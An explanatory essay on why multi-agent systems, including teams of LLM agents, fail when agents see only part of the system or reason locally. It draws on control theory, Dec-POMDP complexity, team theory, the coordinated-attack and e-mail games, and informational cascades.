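# How Partial Information and Local Reasoning Cause System-Wide Failures in Multi-Agent Systems

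## What does it mean for a system to fail when none of its agents does anything unreasonable?

A multi-agent system is a set of agents in a shared environment, where what one agent does changes what the others face. An agent here is anything that observes, chooses and acts, such as a person, a firm, a trading program or an AI system. Drivers on a road network form a multi-agent system, as do banks that lend to one another. Teams of LLM agents, whose choices come from a large language model, usually with tools and memory, do too. These systems sometimes break down even though every agent in them acted sensibly. Examples include traffic jams and the 2010 flash crash in US shares.

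Economists and control engineers have worked on this problem for decades. It now also matters for AI, because organisations are starting to deploy LLM agents in groups. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that a group of agents can be unsafe even when each agent is safe. Their claim concerns systems in which a single organisation configures and deploys every agent, so hostile outsiders cannot be the cause.

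### Seeing part of the system, and thinking about part of it

Partial observability means that at least two different states of the system look the same to an agent, so the agent has to act the same way in both. This does harm only when the states call for different actions.

Localised reasoning means that an agent chooses its actions using a model of only its own part of the system. The model leaves out how other agents respond and how the agent's actions affect them.

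Partial information and local reasoning can each occur without the other, though people often conflate them. Chess players can see the whole board, but a beginner who plans an attack without considering the opponent's reply is still reasoning locally. A good bridge player thinks about all four hands, including what her partner will infer from her bids, but cannot see most of the cards. LLM agents seem prone to the chess beginner's mistake. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that can formally predict a partner's move but then fail to act on the prediction. Giving such an agent more information would probably help little.

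A systemic failure is a breakdown of the whole system's function that arises from how its parts interact rather than from a fault in any one part. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) offers a stricter definition for language models. It calls a collective property an "emergent systemic risk" if evaluations of single models cannot reveal it, it comes from the structure and dynamics of interaction, and it makes the system less safe, reliable or accountable. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so the definition is a proposal about what to look for. Under the first condition, someone could test every agent separately, find that each one passes, and learn nothing about the failure.

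Here, an agent acts reasonably if its choice makes sense given what it has observed and has good grounds to believe, even if it is wrong about the world.

### Two blankets with crossed controls

In a simple constructed example, two people sleep side by side under separate electric blankets, each with its own dial. Both want 30 degrees. Somebody has swapped the cables, so each person's dial controls the other's blanket, and neither of them knows. Each follows a sensible rule of comparing the temperature they feel with the one they want, then adjusting their own dial to correct half the gap.

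Suppose dial A starts at 30.5 and dial B at 29.5. Sleeper A lies under the blanket that dial B controls, feels half a degree too cold, and turns dial A up by a quarter of a degree. Sleeper B feels half a degree too warm and turns dial B down by the same amount. The dials now stand at 30.75 and 29.25. Sleeper A is now colder, sleeper B is warmer, and both have a stronger reason to turn their dials again.

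Write *a* and *b* for how far each dial stands above 30. One round of adjustment gives

new *a* = *a* − *b*/2  and  new *b* = *b* − *a*/2.

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the new difference between the dials is 1.5 times the old one. If the wiring is correct, each sleeper's correction acts on their own blanket, so the equations become new *a* = *a*/2 and new *b* = *b*/2, and the difference halves.

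| Adjustments | Dial A, crossed | Dial B, crossed | Difference, crossed | Difference, correct wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.5 | 29.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 30.75 | 29.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 31.1 | 28.9 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 27.5 | 5.1 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 42.8 | 17.2 | 25.6 | 0.004 |

After eight adjustments, one sleeper is at about 43 degrees and the other at 17. Real dials would reach their limits, one at the maximum and the other at the minimum. This is self-reinforcing feedback, in which the response to a disturbance enlarges it. The average of the two dials stays at 30 throughout, so a monitor that tracked only the average would not detect the problem.

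Smaller corrections delay the failure but don't prevent it. If each sleeper corrects a tenth of the gap instead of half, the difference grows by a factor of 1.1 per round and reaches the same 26 degrees after 34 rounds instead of eight.

After turning the dial up several times and getting colder each time, sleeper A ought to suspect that something is wrong. The obvious suspicion is that the dial works backwards. If both sleepers conclude this and reverse their corrections, the difference between the dials shrinks, but any error the dials have in common grows by a factor of 1.5 each round, so both sleepers get too hot or both get too cold. If only one of them reverses, the temperatures oscillate, and the swings widen by about 12% a round. To get out, the sleepers need a hypothesis about the wiring, and neither has much reason to form one from what they can feel on one side of the bed.

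The same structure occurs in real plants. *Numbers Beat Words* (2026) examines a set of coupled water tanks in which each pump mainly moves the level that the other pump's controller is trying to hold. Engineers summarise such coupling with a ratio. They take a control's effect on its own target with the other controller off, and divide it by the effect with the other controller holding its own target steady. The ratio is 1 if the two loops do not interact, and negative if the control's effect changes direction once the other controller is running. For these tanks it is −0.06, which suggests that each loop should not be left to correct only its own error. In the settings that worked, which tests on each loop in isolation could not have found, one loop did nearly all the correcting while the other gently counteracted it.

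### Two tests for telling failures apart

Many group failures have nothing to do with partial views. It helps to sort them by asking whether the failure would vanish if every agent knew the full state of the system, and whether it would vanish if all the agents shared one goal.

The blanket failure comes from missing information. The answer to the full-information test is yes, provided that "full state" includes how the parts connect. Sleepers who could read both dials and both thermometers would make exactly the same corrections if they still believed that the near dial heated the near blanket, but they would swap dials if they knew how the cables ran. The answer to the shared-goal test is no, because a couple who cared about each other's comfort as much as their own would still turn the same dials the same way.

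| | A shared goal would end it | A shared goal would not end it |
|---|---|---|
| **Full information would end it** | Mixed case: a used-car sale that collapses because the buyer cannot trust the seller | Information failure: the crossed blankets |
| **Full information would not end it** | Conflict of interest, collusion, sabotage | Localised reasoning that ignores the information, or plain individual error |

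Overfishing results from a conflict between each crew's interests and those of the whole fleet. Every crew can watch the stock decline and still have a reason to keep fishing, since most of the benefit of restraint goes to other crews. Economists call the harm each crew does to the others an externality, meaning an effect on others that an agent leaves out of its decisions.

The shared-goal test has to cover the people the system is supposed to serve as well as the agents inside it, because sellers who collude to keep prices up may already share a goal with each other but not with their customers. Sabotage is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because full information might let the other agents catch the saboteur, though it would not change the saboteur's motive.

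Individual error falls in the same cell as localised reasoning, so a further check is needed to tell them apart. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), a study of how to locate faults in teams of LLM agents, looks for the earliest step at which replacing one agent's action with an ideal one would turn the failure into a success. Such a step exists if a sleeper with normal wiring misreads the dial and sets it to 80. With crossed wiring, a sleeper who happened to set one dial exactly equal to the other would stop the divergence, but if the dials differed by a hundredth of a degree, the gap would grow back to 26 degrees in about 20 rounds, so blaming any single turn of a dial would miss the cause.

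The tests are thought experiments, and real cases rarely give clean answers. In a used-car sale, a case economists have studied since the 1970s, the seller knows the car's condition and the buyer does not. Full information would save the sale, and so would a shared goal, because the buyer could then believe the seller.

### Where the subject sits among multi-agent risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report with several dozen contributors, gives the most widely shared classification of these failures for AI. It sorts them by the agents' incentives. Failure to cooperate is miscoordination if the agents have the same goal and conflict if their goals differ. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as in a market. One of the report's examples is German petrol stations, where the spread of adaptive pricing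 algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

The researchers ran a small experiment on miscoordination. They fine-tuned one language model on US driving rules, under which cars move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which cars move left. The untuned models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the tuned pair failed in 31. Each tuned model was competent by the rules it had learned, and both had the same aim. The researchers deliberately built in the incompatibility and used GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, so we can't infer much from the results about how often this would happen on a road. The experiment does show that training each agent well for its own setting can make the pair worse at coordinating.

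Alongside the three failure modes, Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors, which are the mechanisms by which a failure can come about:

- information asymmetries
- network effects
- selection pressures
- destabilising dynamics
- problems of commitment and trust
- emergent agency (goals or capabilities that only the group has)
- multi-agent security

They stress that the list is not exhaustive and that its items overlap. For example, a conflict might begin with an information asymmetry, escalate through destabilising dynamics and persist because of a lack of trust.

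For failures from partial views, the risk factors are more useful than the failure modes, as the blanket example shows. Hammond and colleagues define miscoordination as requiring that agents have identical preferences over outcomes. If each sleeper cares about both people's comfort, the night is a case of miscoordination. If each cares only about their own, the same night counts as conflict, since both could have been better off. The dials, the cables and the factor of 1.5 are the same in both cases.

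Three of the seven factors matter most here. Information asymmetries are differences in what agents know about matters relevant to a joint action. Destabilising dynamics, which the sleepers set off, occur when agents adapt to one another in a runaway loop. Network effects arise from the pattern of connections, and they allow a component to work as intended locally while contributing to harm globally. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with 100 news articles that a language model rewrote repeatedly in different styles. At the start, the model could answer about 96% of factual questions about an article from its text, but by the eighth rewrite the figure was under 60%. If the loss were spread evenly, each rewrite would have reduced the figure by 6 or 7%, which an editor checking only one rewrite might well accept.

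### When local information is enough

Much of economics suggests that agents with partial views need not get into trouble. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that an economy depends on knowledge no single mind could hold, such as which machine stands half idle, who has surplus stock, and which ship is sailing with an empty hold. His followers call this kind of information "local knowledge", though according to Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* he never used the phrase. Hayek was replying to Oskar Lange, an economist who defended a form of market socialism with central planning.

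Hayek's example is tin. Suppose a mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers who know nothing about the cause use less tin and switch to substitutes, which become more expensive, and the adjustment spreads through the economy. Hayek says this works because people who watch a few prices have "limited individual fields of vision" that "sufficiently overlap". He did not claim that the adjustment is perfect, and it works less well as prices become rigid, but he thought it a marvel that tens of thousands of people move in the right direction. Like the blankets, the tin story is a constructed example, and he offered no measurements. But markets do get tin to factories without anyone overseeing the whole, and any account of how partial views cause failure has to allow for that.

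The two examples are compatible because the agent's response affects the local signal differently in each. A price condenses the distant events that matter to a tin user into one number, and when the user responds by buying less, this eases the shortage that moved the price. The temperature a sleeper feels is just as accurate and current, but with crossed cables the sleeper's response changes it only through the other sleeper, and in the wrong direction. Correct wiring gives the sleepers no extra information. Each still feels the same blanket and follows the same rule, but the gap between the dials shrinks to 1/256 of a degree.

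So whether a system fails does not depend only on how much each agent can see. Local information tends to suffice when the signal an agent watches reflects what matters for its decision, and when its response pushes the system back towards the desired state. Either condition can fail in a market too. Buyers may copy one another until their purchases no longer reflect what each of them privately knows, as in an information cascade, and a falling price may lead holders to sell rather than buy.

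Control theorists can sometimes determine exactly when local information is enough for optimal control. *Conditions for Complete Decentralization of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) examines when a set of controllers, each reading only its own part of a system, can match the best controller that reads everything, meaning the one with the lowest weighted sum of squared errors and squared effort. In one example, two heated chambers share a wall, and the condition is an equality between ratios of heat flows that few real buildings would satisfy exactly. A small deviation should reduce performance only slightly, though, so purely local control can be good enough in many systems where it is not strictly optimal.

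## Why is it hard to act well together from partial views, even with a shared goal?

Agents that each observe only their own part of a system can sometimes perform as well as a single controller that observes all of it, but only if each agent has the right rule to follow. Finding these rules is hard, even when the agents share a goal and a planner who understands the whole system writes the rules in advance.

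### Two agents, two doors and a tiger

Researchers usually state the problem as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) includes a standard toy example in which two agents are in a hallway with two doors, one hiding treasure and the other a tiger. At each step, each agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen for an unreliable hint about where the tiger is. Opening the treasure door earns a reward, which is greater if both agents open it at the same time, and opening the tiger's door brings a severe penalty.

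Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define a two-agent Dec-POMDP by these components:

- a set of states *S* (tiger on the left, tiger on the right)
- a set of actions for each agent, *A*₁ and *A*₂
- a transition table *P*, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and both actions
- a reward function *R*, which pays a single amount to the team
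- a set of possible observations for each agent, Ω₁ and Ω₂
- an observation table *O*, which gives the probability of each pair of observations
- a horizon *T*, the number of steps

Each agent follows a local policy, a rule that chooses an action based on the sequence of observations the agent has received so far. A joint policy consists of one local policy per agent, and the aim is to find the one with the highest expected total reward. The planner can use full knowledge of the problem to work out the policies, much as many machine-learning methods train agents on shared information before running them separately. Once the agents start acting, each has only its own observations. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes teams of separately running LLM agents in the same way, with added terms for how much text each agent can read and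 write.

The one-agent problem has two versions. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the state and needs only a rule that gives an action for each state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent has partial information about the state, but it can summarize everything it has observed as a belief, which assigns a probability to each state, and plan from that.

With two agents, a belief about the state is no longer enough to choose an action. Suppose one agent has heard the tiger on the left twice. Whether it should open the right door depends on whether its partner is about to open that door too. That depends on what the partner has heard and on the partner's policy, so the planner has to choose the two policies together.

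### How hard the planning is

Bernstein and colleagues compared the difficulty of finding the best policy in each model, for horizons shorter than the number of states.

| Model | What the agents observe | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | One agent sees the state | P-complete |
| POMDP | One agent sees hints | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-MDP | Several agents, whose observations together reveal the state | NEXP-complete |
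| Dec-POMDP | Several agents, whose observations together may not reveal the state | NEXP-complete |

Computers can solve problems in P in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Problems in NEXP can have exponentially long solutions, so even checking a correct guess can take exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ, so no method can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. If a widely believed conjecture is true, the worst cases take more than exponential time.

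The Dec-MDP row is probably the most surprising. The agents' combined observations determine the state exactly, but the problem is still as hard as the general one, purely because the observations are split among different agents.

The proof shows the source of the difficulty through a puzzle about covering a square board with tiles, with rules about which types may be neighbours. The environment privately gives each agent one square and asks for a tile. It penalises the pair if they name different tiles for the same square, or incompatible tiles for neighbouring squares. Neither agent knows which square the other received, so they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they agree in advance on a complete, consistent tiling of the whole board. Writing down the width of a board 1,024 squares across takes only eleven binary digits, but the tiling must cover over a million squares.

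The theorem concerns the worst case, and many real problems are easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein identify classes of problems ranging in complexity from NEXP to P, based on features such as whether one agent's actions affect another's part of the state. The theorem is also about finding the best plan, and following a plan can be trivial once it is found. But accepting a plan that falls short of the best does not always help, because finding one guaranteed to come within a fixed margin of the best is just as hard in the worst case.

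Counting policies shows the scale of the problem. An agent's policy is a tree, with an action at each node and a branch for each possible observation. With two possible observations, a four-step tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 nodes. With three actions available at each node, as in the tiger problem, one agent has 3¹⁵ deterministic policies, and two agents have 3³⁰ joint policies.

| Steps | Nodes in the tree | Policies for one agent | Joint policies for two |
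|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4.8 million |
| 4 | 15 | 14 million | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10²⁹ |

Checking every joint policy at a billion per second would take a little over two days for four steps and about 12 trillion years for five. Good algorithms are faster because they skip most of the candidates. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) points out that the number of joint policies is still doubly exponential in the number of steps. This is because the size of a policy tree grows exponentially with the number of steps, and that size appears in the exponent.

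### When nobody can improve things alone

One shortcut is to fix one agent's policy, find the best reply for the other, swap roles, and repeat until neither policy changes, so that each round is a one-agent problem. Team theory, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed in the 1950s and 1960s, explains how this can go wrong. It defines a team as a group whose members share one payoff but have different information.

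The difficulty appears even without any uncertainty about the world. Suppose two colleagues each choose between options X and Y without consulting, and the team receives the following amounts:

| | Second chooses X | Second chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses X** | 10 | 0 |
| **First chooses Y** | 0 | 6 |

If both colleagues are choosing Y, either one who switches alone cuts the team's payoff from 6 to 0. Each choice is the best reply to the other, even though the team gets 4 less than it could. Team theorists call such a pair of choices person-by-person optimal. A colleague who thinks the other will choose X with probability *p* expects 10*p* from X and 6(1 − *p*) from Y, so switching to X is better whenever *p* is above 3/8.

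It is easy to see that X is better in a table this small, but a table of 10¹⁴ joint policies is too large to inspect. The shortcut stops at the first pair it reaches that no single change improves, even if a better pair exists.

Radner identified conditions under which a joint policy that no agent can improve by a small change of its own is also the best one overall. His theorem, set out in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018), applies to static teams, in which no agent's action affects what another observes. It assumes that the team's cost is convex and differentiable in the agents' actions, along with some technical conditions. Convexity means that the cost of a compromise between two joint actions is never higher than the average of their costs, which rules out local optima that are worse than the best solution. The X and Y game has no compromises,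 and its two good outcomes are separated by outcomes worth zero. Later researchers relaxed the technical conditions, and *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) shows that it can be enough for the cost to be convex on average, given what the agents observe.

Differentiability matters too. Suppose two people lift a table, and the team's payoff is the height of the lower end minus a small penalty for effort. The team's loss, which is the negative of this payoff, is convex, but it has a kink wherever the ends are level, so it isn't differentiable there. At such a point, neither person can improve the payoff by lifting further alone, even though lifting together would improve it.

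### When an action is also a message

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a problem with only two decisions that does not meet Radner's condition. It can be described using a cart that starts at a random distance from zero on a line. The first controller sees exactly where the cart is and can push it, but this adds a penalty that grows with the square of the push. The second controller then gets a noisy reading of the new position and can move the cart without penalty. The team's total penalty also includes the square of the cart's final distance from zero.

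A single controller that remembered the first reading would leave the cart alone and then move it exactly to zero, with no penalty. Two controllers that cannot communicate need a cleverer strategy. Most engineers would first try linear rules, which move the cart in proportion to each controller's reading, because such rules are optimal in the standard one-controller problem with quadratic penalties and bell-shaped noise.

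Suppose the starting position has a standard deviation of 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a push of one unit costs 0.04. The best linear rules then cost about 0.96 on average. In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first controller pushes the cart to exactly +5 or −5, whichever is on the cart's side of zero. The second controller can then nearly always tell from its noisy reading which of the two positions the cart is in, so it can bring the cart to zero almost perfectly, and the average total cost falls to about 0.40. In about two-thirds of cases, the first controller pushes the cart away from zero, even though the team wants it there. The push still lowers the total cost because it helps the second controller locate the cart. *Joint Communication and Control* (2024) describes this effect as making the signals more distinguishable.

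This rules out the simple cases because the first controller's rule determines what the second controller's reading means, so the team is no longer static. The best rule for each controller depends on the other's rule in a way that allows many separate local optima. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last decision, does not apply either because, according to *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025), the second controller does not have both readings. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2020), in *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies*, reported that after half a century the only known exact solutions were person-by-person optimal.

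This difficulty doesn't seem to depend on a peculiar choice of costs and noise. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, studied variants with bounded noise and with an adversarial disturbance. In both, rules that push the state to one of a few fixed points beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor. The same rules always came within a constant factor of the best possible, so a team that can't find the optimum may still be able to do reasonably well.

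### Why talking may not settle it

Witsenhausen's controllers would have no problem if the first could send its observation to the second. But messages take time and sometimes get lost, and the coordinated attack problem shows how much even a small chance of loss can hinder coordination.

Two generals are camped on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together and lose badly if only one attacks. Neither plans to attack unless they exchange messages, and the enemy may capture any messenger. General A sends word to attack at dawn. A cannot be sure the message will arrive, so B sends a confirmation. B cannot be sure the confirmation will arrive, so A confirms the confirmation, and so on.

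No number of confirmations is enough. Suppose some protocol gets both generals to attack, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which they do. The sender of the last message can't know whether it arrived, and so attacks even if it is lost. The other general must then attack too, or the sender would attack alone. Both generals would therefore attack with one fewer message delivered, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. The only remaining possibility is that they attack with no messages at all, which they are unwilling to do.

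Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, traced this to the need for common knowledge, meaning a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on without end. They proved that under any correct protocol, the attack must be common knowledge when the generals attack. They also proved, as *Common knowledge revisited* recounts, that if message delivery is never guaranteed, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without them. Each delivered message adds one level of "A knows that B knows", but the attack requires infinitely many.

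Even if messages always arrived, each would be useful only to a receiver who knew the rule the sender used to choose it. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) proves a version of this for two agents who must agree on a value of 0 or 1. The value one agent picks can become common knowledge only if that agent's strategy is already common knowledge.

The generals' problem requires certainty, and Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, gave an example in which near certainty does not work almost as well. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, the players are Lizzi and Joanna, and the first of two possible situations has probability 0.51 and the second 0.49. Only Lizzi learns which one they are in. In the second situation, their computers automatically exchange messages: Lizzi's sends one to Joanna, Joanna's confirms it, Lizzi's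 confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent.

Suppose 1% of messages get lost, and use these simplified payoffs. Action A pays each player 2 if both choose it in the first situation, and otherwise pays nothing. Action B pays each player 2 if both choose it in the second situation, and otherwise costs whoever chose it 4. The argument then goes as follows:

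1. If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, she knows they are in the first situation, where B can only lose. She chooses A.
2. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, then either they are in the first situation (0.51) or the first message got lost (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). The first situation is about 99% likely, and Lizzi chooses A in it, so Joanna chooses A.
3. If Lizzi's computer has sent one message, she knows they are in the second situation. Either her message got lost (0.01) or Joanna's confirmation did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099), so the chance that Joanna received nothing is slightly over half. Joanna would then choose A, so B earns Lizzi at most 2 × 0.4975 − 4 × 0.5025, or about −1. She chooses A.
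4. If Joanna's computer has sent one message, she faces the same odds about whether Lizzi received it, and Lizzi would choose A if she had not. Joanna chooses A.

The same step repeats for every later message. In the second situation, the computers exchange about 100 messages on average and both players know that B is the right action, yet both choose A. *Faulty Communication* finds the same result with more realistic timing and with more than two players, so it does not depend on the artificial set-up.

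### When near-certainty is enough

Coordination fails in the e-mail game because neither player becomes confident enough that the other will choose B. Given the payoffs above, B is worth choosing in the second situation only if the other player will choose it with a probability over 2/3. After any number of messages, each player thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other is one step behind, so her confidence never gets above a half. Without the confirmations, a plan to choose B would hold. Suppose the computers send only a single message, and Lizzi chooses B whenever she sends it and Joanna whenever she receives it. Lizzi then expects 2 × 0.99 − 4 × 0.01 = 1.94 from B and 0 from A, so she has good reason to keep to the plan.

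Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced the general concept, common *p*-belief, in 1989. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does, and so on. When the single message arrives, the second situation is common 0.99-belief. The e-mail exchange produces many levels of actual knowledge, but common *p*-belief only for *p* below one half.

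Approximate common knowledge is therefore enough when three conditions hold. The probability must exceed the threshold set by the payoffs, which was 2/3 here and only 3/8 in the X and Y game. It must also stay above that threshold at every level of reasoning about what the other agent believes. A single message or a public announcement can achieve this, but a chain of private confirmations cannot. Finally, the agents must expect the same plan, because always choosing A remains stable even with the single message.

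A truly shared goal helps more than the e-mail game suggests. Rubinstein's players are not quite a team, since when their choices don't match, only the one who chose B loses. If both lost 4, Lizzi could choose B whenever she knew it was right, and Joanna could choose B whenever she had received any message. Neither would want to deviate, even with all the confirmations still being exchanged. That rule fails only if the first message is lost, which happens about once in 200 games. Similarly, the impossibility theorem applies only to generals who will accept no risk, and two generals who would accept a 1% risk of attacking alone could coordinate with one messenger.

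### Approximate planners and language models

Much recent work on Dec-POMDPs seeks a good joint policy that no agent can improve alone, rather than the best one. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) gives each agent a few memory states in place of its full history and improves the agents' policies by repeated best replies. The method reaches a local optimum in polynomial time, and it came close to the global optimum on several benchmark problems. Because a local optimum could be as poor as both colleagues choosing Y, the method also makes the agents favour risk, which in that game would make X attractive at a lower level of confidence. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) takes a similar approach to large problems in which the outcome of every action is certain.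 Even in these problems, the number of possible histories grows rapidly because the agents don't know where they start.

LLM agents face these problems without a planner to write their policies, and often with partners they have never met. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall and Bob has to name it. Alice can signal with a light at no penalty, remove the wall for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. The pair earn 10 if Bob guesses correctly and lose 10 if he guesses wrong, though he can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5. If they had agreed what the light meant, using it would earn them 10 every time. If each picks a meaning at random, it earns nothing on average, so the sensible choice for strangers is to remove the wall for a net reward of 5.

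The models often failed to do this. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 and scored zero or less in 53% of games, while two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5. In one game between different models, Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged that any code would be arbitrary but chose "light on" for a cat as the usual mapping. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "light on" naturally meant a dog. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, its rate of removing the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%. It turned the light on whether it saw a cat or a dog, so Bob could not use the light to tell which animal was there.

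Newer models don't clearly fix this. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues suspect that models both reason poorly about their partner and fail to notice that no convention exists, but their experiments cannot separate the two causes.

When both agents were also given a written principle that ruled out arbitrary conventions, both Grok and GPT-5.2 removed the wall every time and scored exactly 5. In a ten-round version, where partners have time to establish a code, the same principle lowered scores from 96 and 83 to 50, because the agents kept giving up points for the safe option. In another game, where a bridge collapses if both agents stay on it too long, Grok's failure rate over 50 runs rose from 14% to 30%, as each agent waited for the other to go first.

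Agents that can talk freely still have to organise the conversation. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave five LLM agents private calendars and asked them to find a 20-minute slot that suited everyone. The agents only had to combine what they knew because, unlike in a hidden profile, no shared fact pointed to a wrong answer. The four models tested, none of them a current frontier model, had success rates between 1% and 22.5% with unstructured conversation. A structured record of availability and rejected slots raised the range to between 2% and 40%, and adding a fixed procedure of searching, proposing and voting raised it to between 42% and 63.5%.

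## How can everyone reason correctly and the group still choose wrongly?

Agents who cannot talk to one another can often watch what the others do. A full restaurant or a rising download count is evidence about what other people know, and it usually makes sense to take it into account. But a choice shows which option somebody picked, not why, and once people start copying one another, their choices stop adding information.

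### A hundred diners and two restaurants

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private signal, such as a friend's tip, that favours one restaurant but may be wrong. All the signals are equally reliable. People arrive one at a time and can see where earlier arrivals went.

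Suppose that 99 of the 100 signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A arrives first. She goes to A. The second person can tell that the first had a signal for A. Her own signal is for B, so the two cancel out, and she also goes to A because the starting odds slightly favour it. She would have gone to A whatever her signal was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons as she did, as does everyone after him. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better.

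Nobody in this example made a mistake. The second person picked the restaurant that was more likely to be good, given what she knew. If she had gone to B anyway, the third person would have known of one signal for each restaurant, added his own for B and gone there, and everyone after him would have followed. Banerjee calls the harm she does to the people behind her a herd externality. Like overfishing, her choice imposes a loss on others, in this case a loss of information.

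### How often the group gets it wrong

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named the effect an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In a cascade, a person's best choice is the same whatever their private signal, so they copy their predecessors. In the simplest version of the model, two options are equally likely to be right, and each person's signal is right with the same probability, independently of the others.

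Let that probability be 70%, and let anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follow their own signal. The cascade then develops as follows:

1. The first person follows her signal.
2. The second person also follows his. If it agrees with the first choice there is no conflict, and if it disagrees the evidence is balanced. The first two choices therefore reveal the first two signals.
3. If both chose A, the third person counts two signals for A. Even if her own is for B, the balance is one signal for A, so A is 70% likely to be right and she chooses it. Her choice reveals nothing, so the fourth person faces the same decision, and so does everyone after him.
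4. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out, and the third person is in the position of the first.

People start copying once one option leads by two. Until then, in each successive pair of people, both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Otherwise they split and the process starts again. The group therefore settles on the wrong option with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 15.5%.

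On average, copying starts after only about 3.4 people have chosen, and the group never uses anyone else's signal. If 101 people with the same kind of signal voted at the same time instead, the majority would be wrong about 0.0013% of the time.

| Each signal is right | One person alone is wrong | Cascade is wrong (ties: own signal) | Cascade is wrong (ties: coin toss) | Majority of 101 is wrong |
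|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 40.1% | 43.4% | 16% |
| 60% | 40% | 30.8% | 36.8% | 2% |
| 70% | 30% | 15.5% | 24.7% | 0.0013% |
| 80% | 20% | 5.9% | 14.3% | practically never |

Copying helps the people who copy. Someone late in the queue is right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% if they used only their own signal. Their accuracy falls short only of what the group could have achieved by combining everyone's signals.

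### What the result depends on

How people break ties affects how often the group chooses wrongly. When signals are 70% accurate, the error rate is 15.5% if people with balanced evidence follow their own signal. It rises to 24.7% if they toss a coin, as Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed, because the second person sometimes joins the first by chance and later people can't tell that she did. In the restaurant example, the starting odds settle every tie in favour of A. With 70% signals, the diners end up at A 38% of the time when B is better, which is worse than one person relying on her own tip. Banerjee used the own-signal rule in his formal model because it minimises herding. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, points out that a second person who overrates her own judgement also reduces herding, since she never tosses the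 coin.

The model also assumes that people see each other's choices but not each other's signals. If they saw the signals, the evidence would keep accumulating and the group would eventually settle on the right option. Discussion doesn't reliably share those signals, because groups often fail to bring out facts that only one member knows. Allowing finer choices can also help. If people had to state a probability, each signal would lead to a slightly different number, and the next person could infer the signal from it. This doesn't work when only the exact right answer earns a reward, as in Banerjee's formal model, where the options are points on a line. People in that model still copy an earlier choice exactly, because adjusting it slightly towards their own signal would gain them nothing.

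Independence also matters, even more for the vote than for the cascade. The 0.0013% figure assumes that each of the 101 agents is right or wrong independently of the others. If 101 LLM agents ran on the same model and shared its errors, their vote would mostly repeat those errors.

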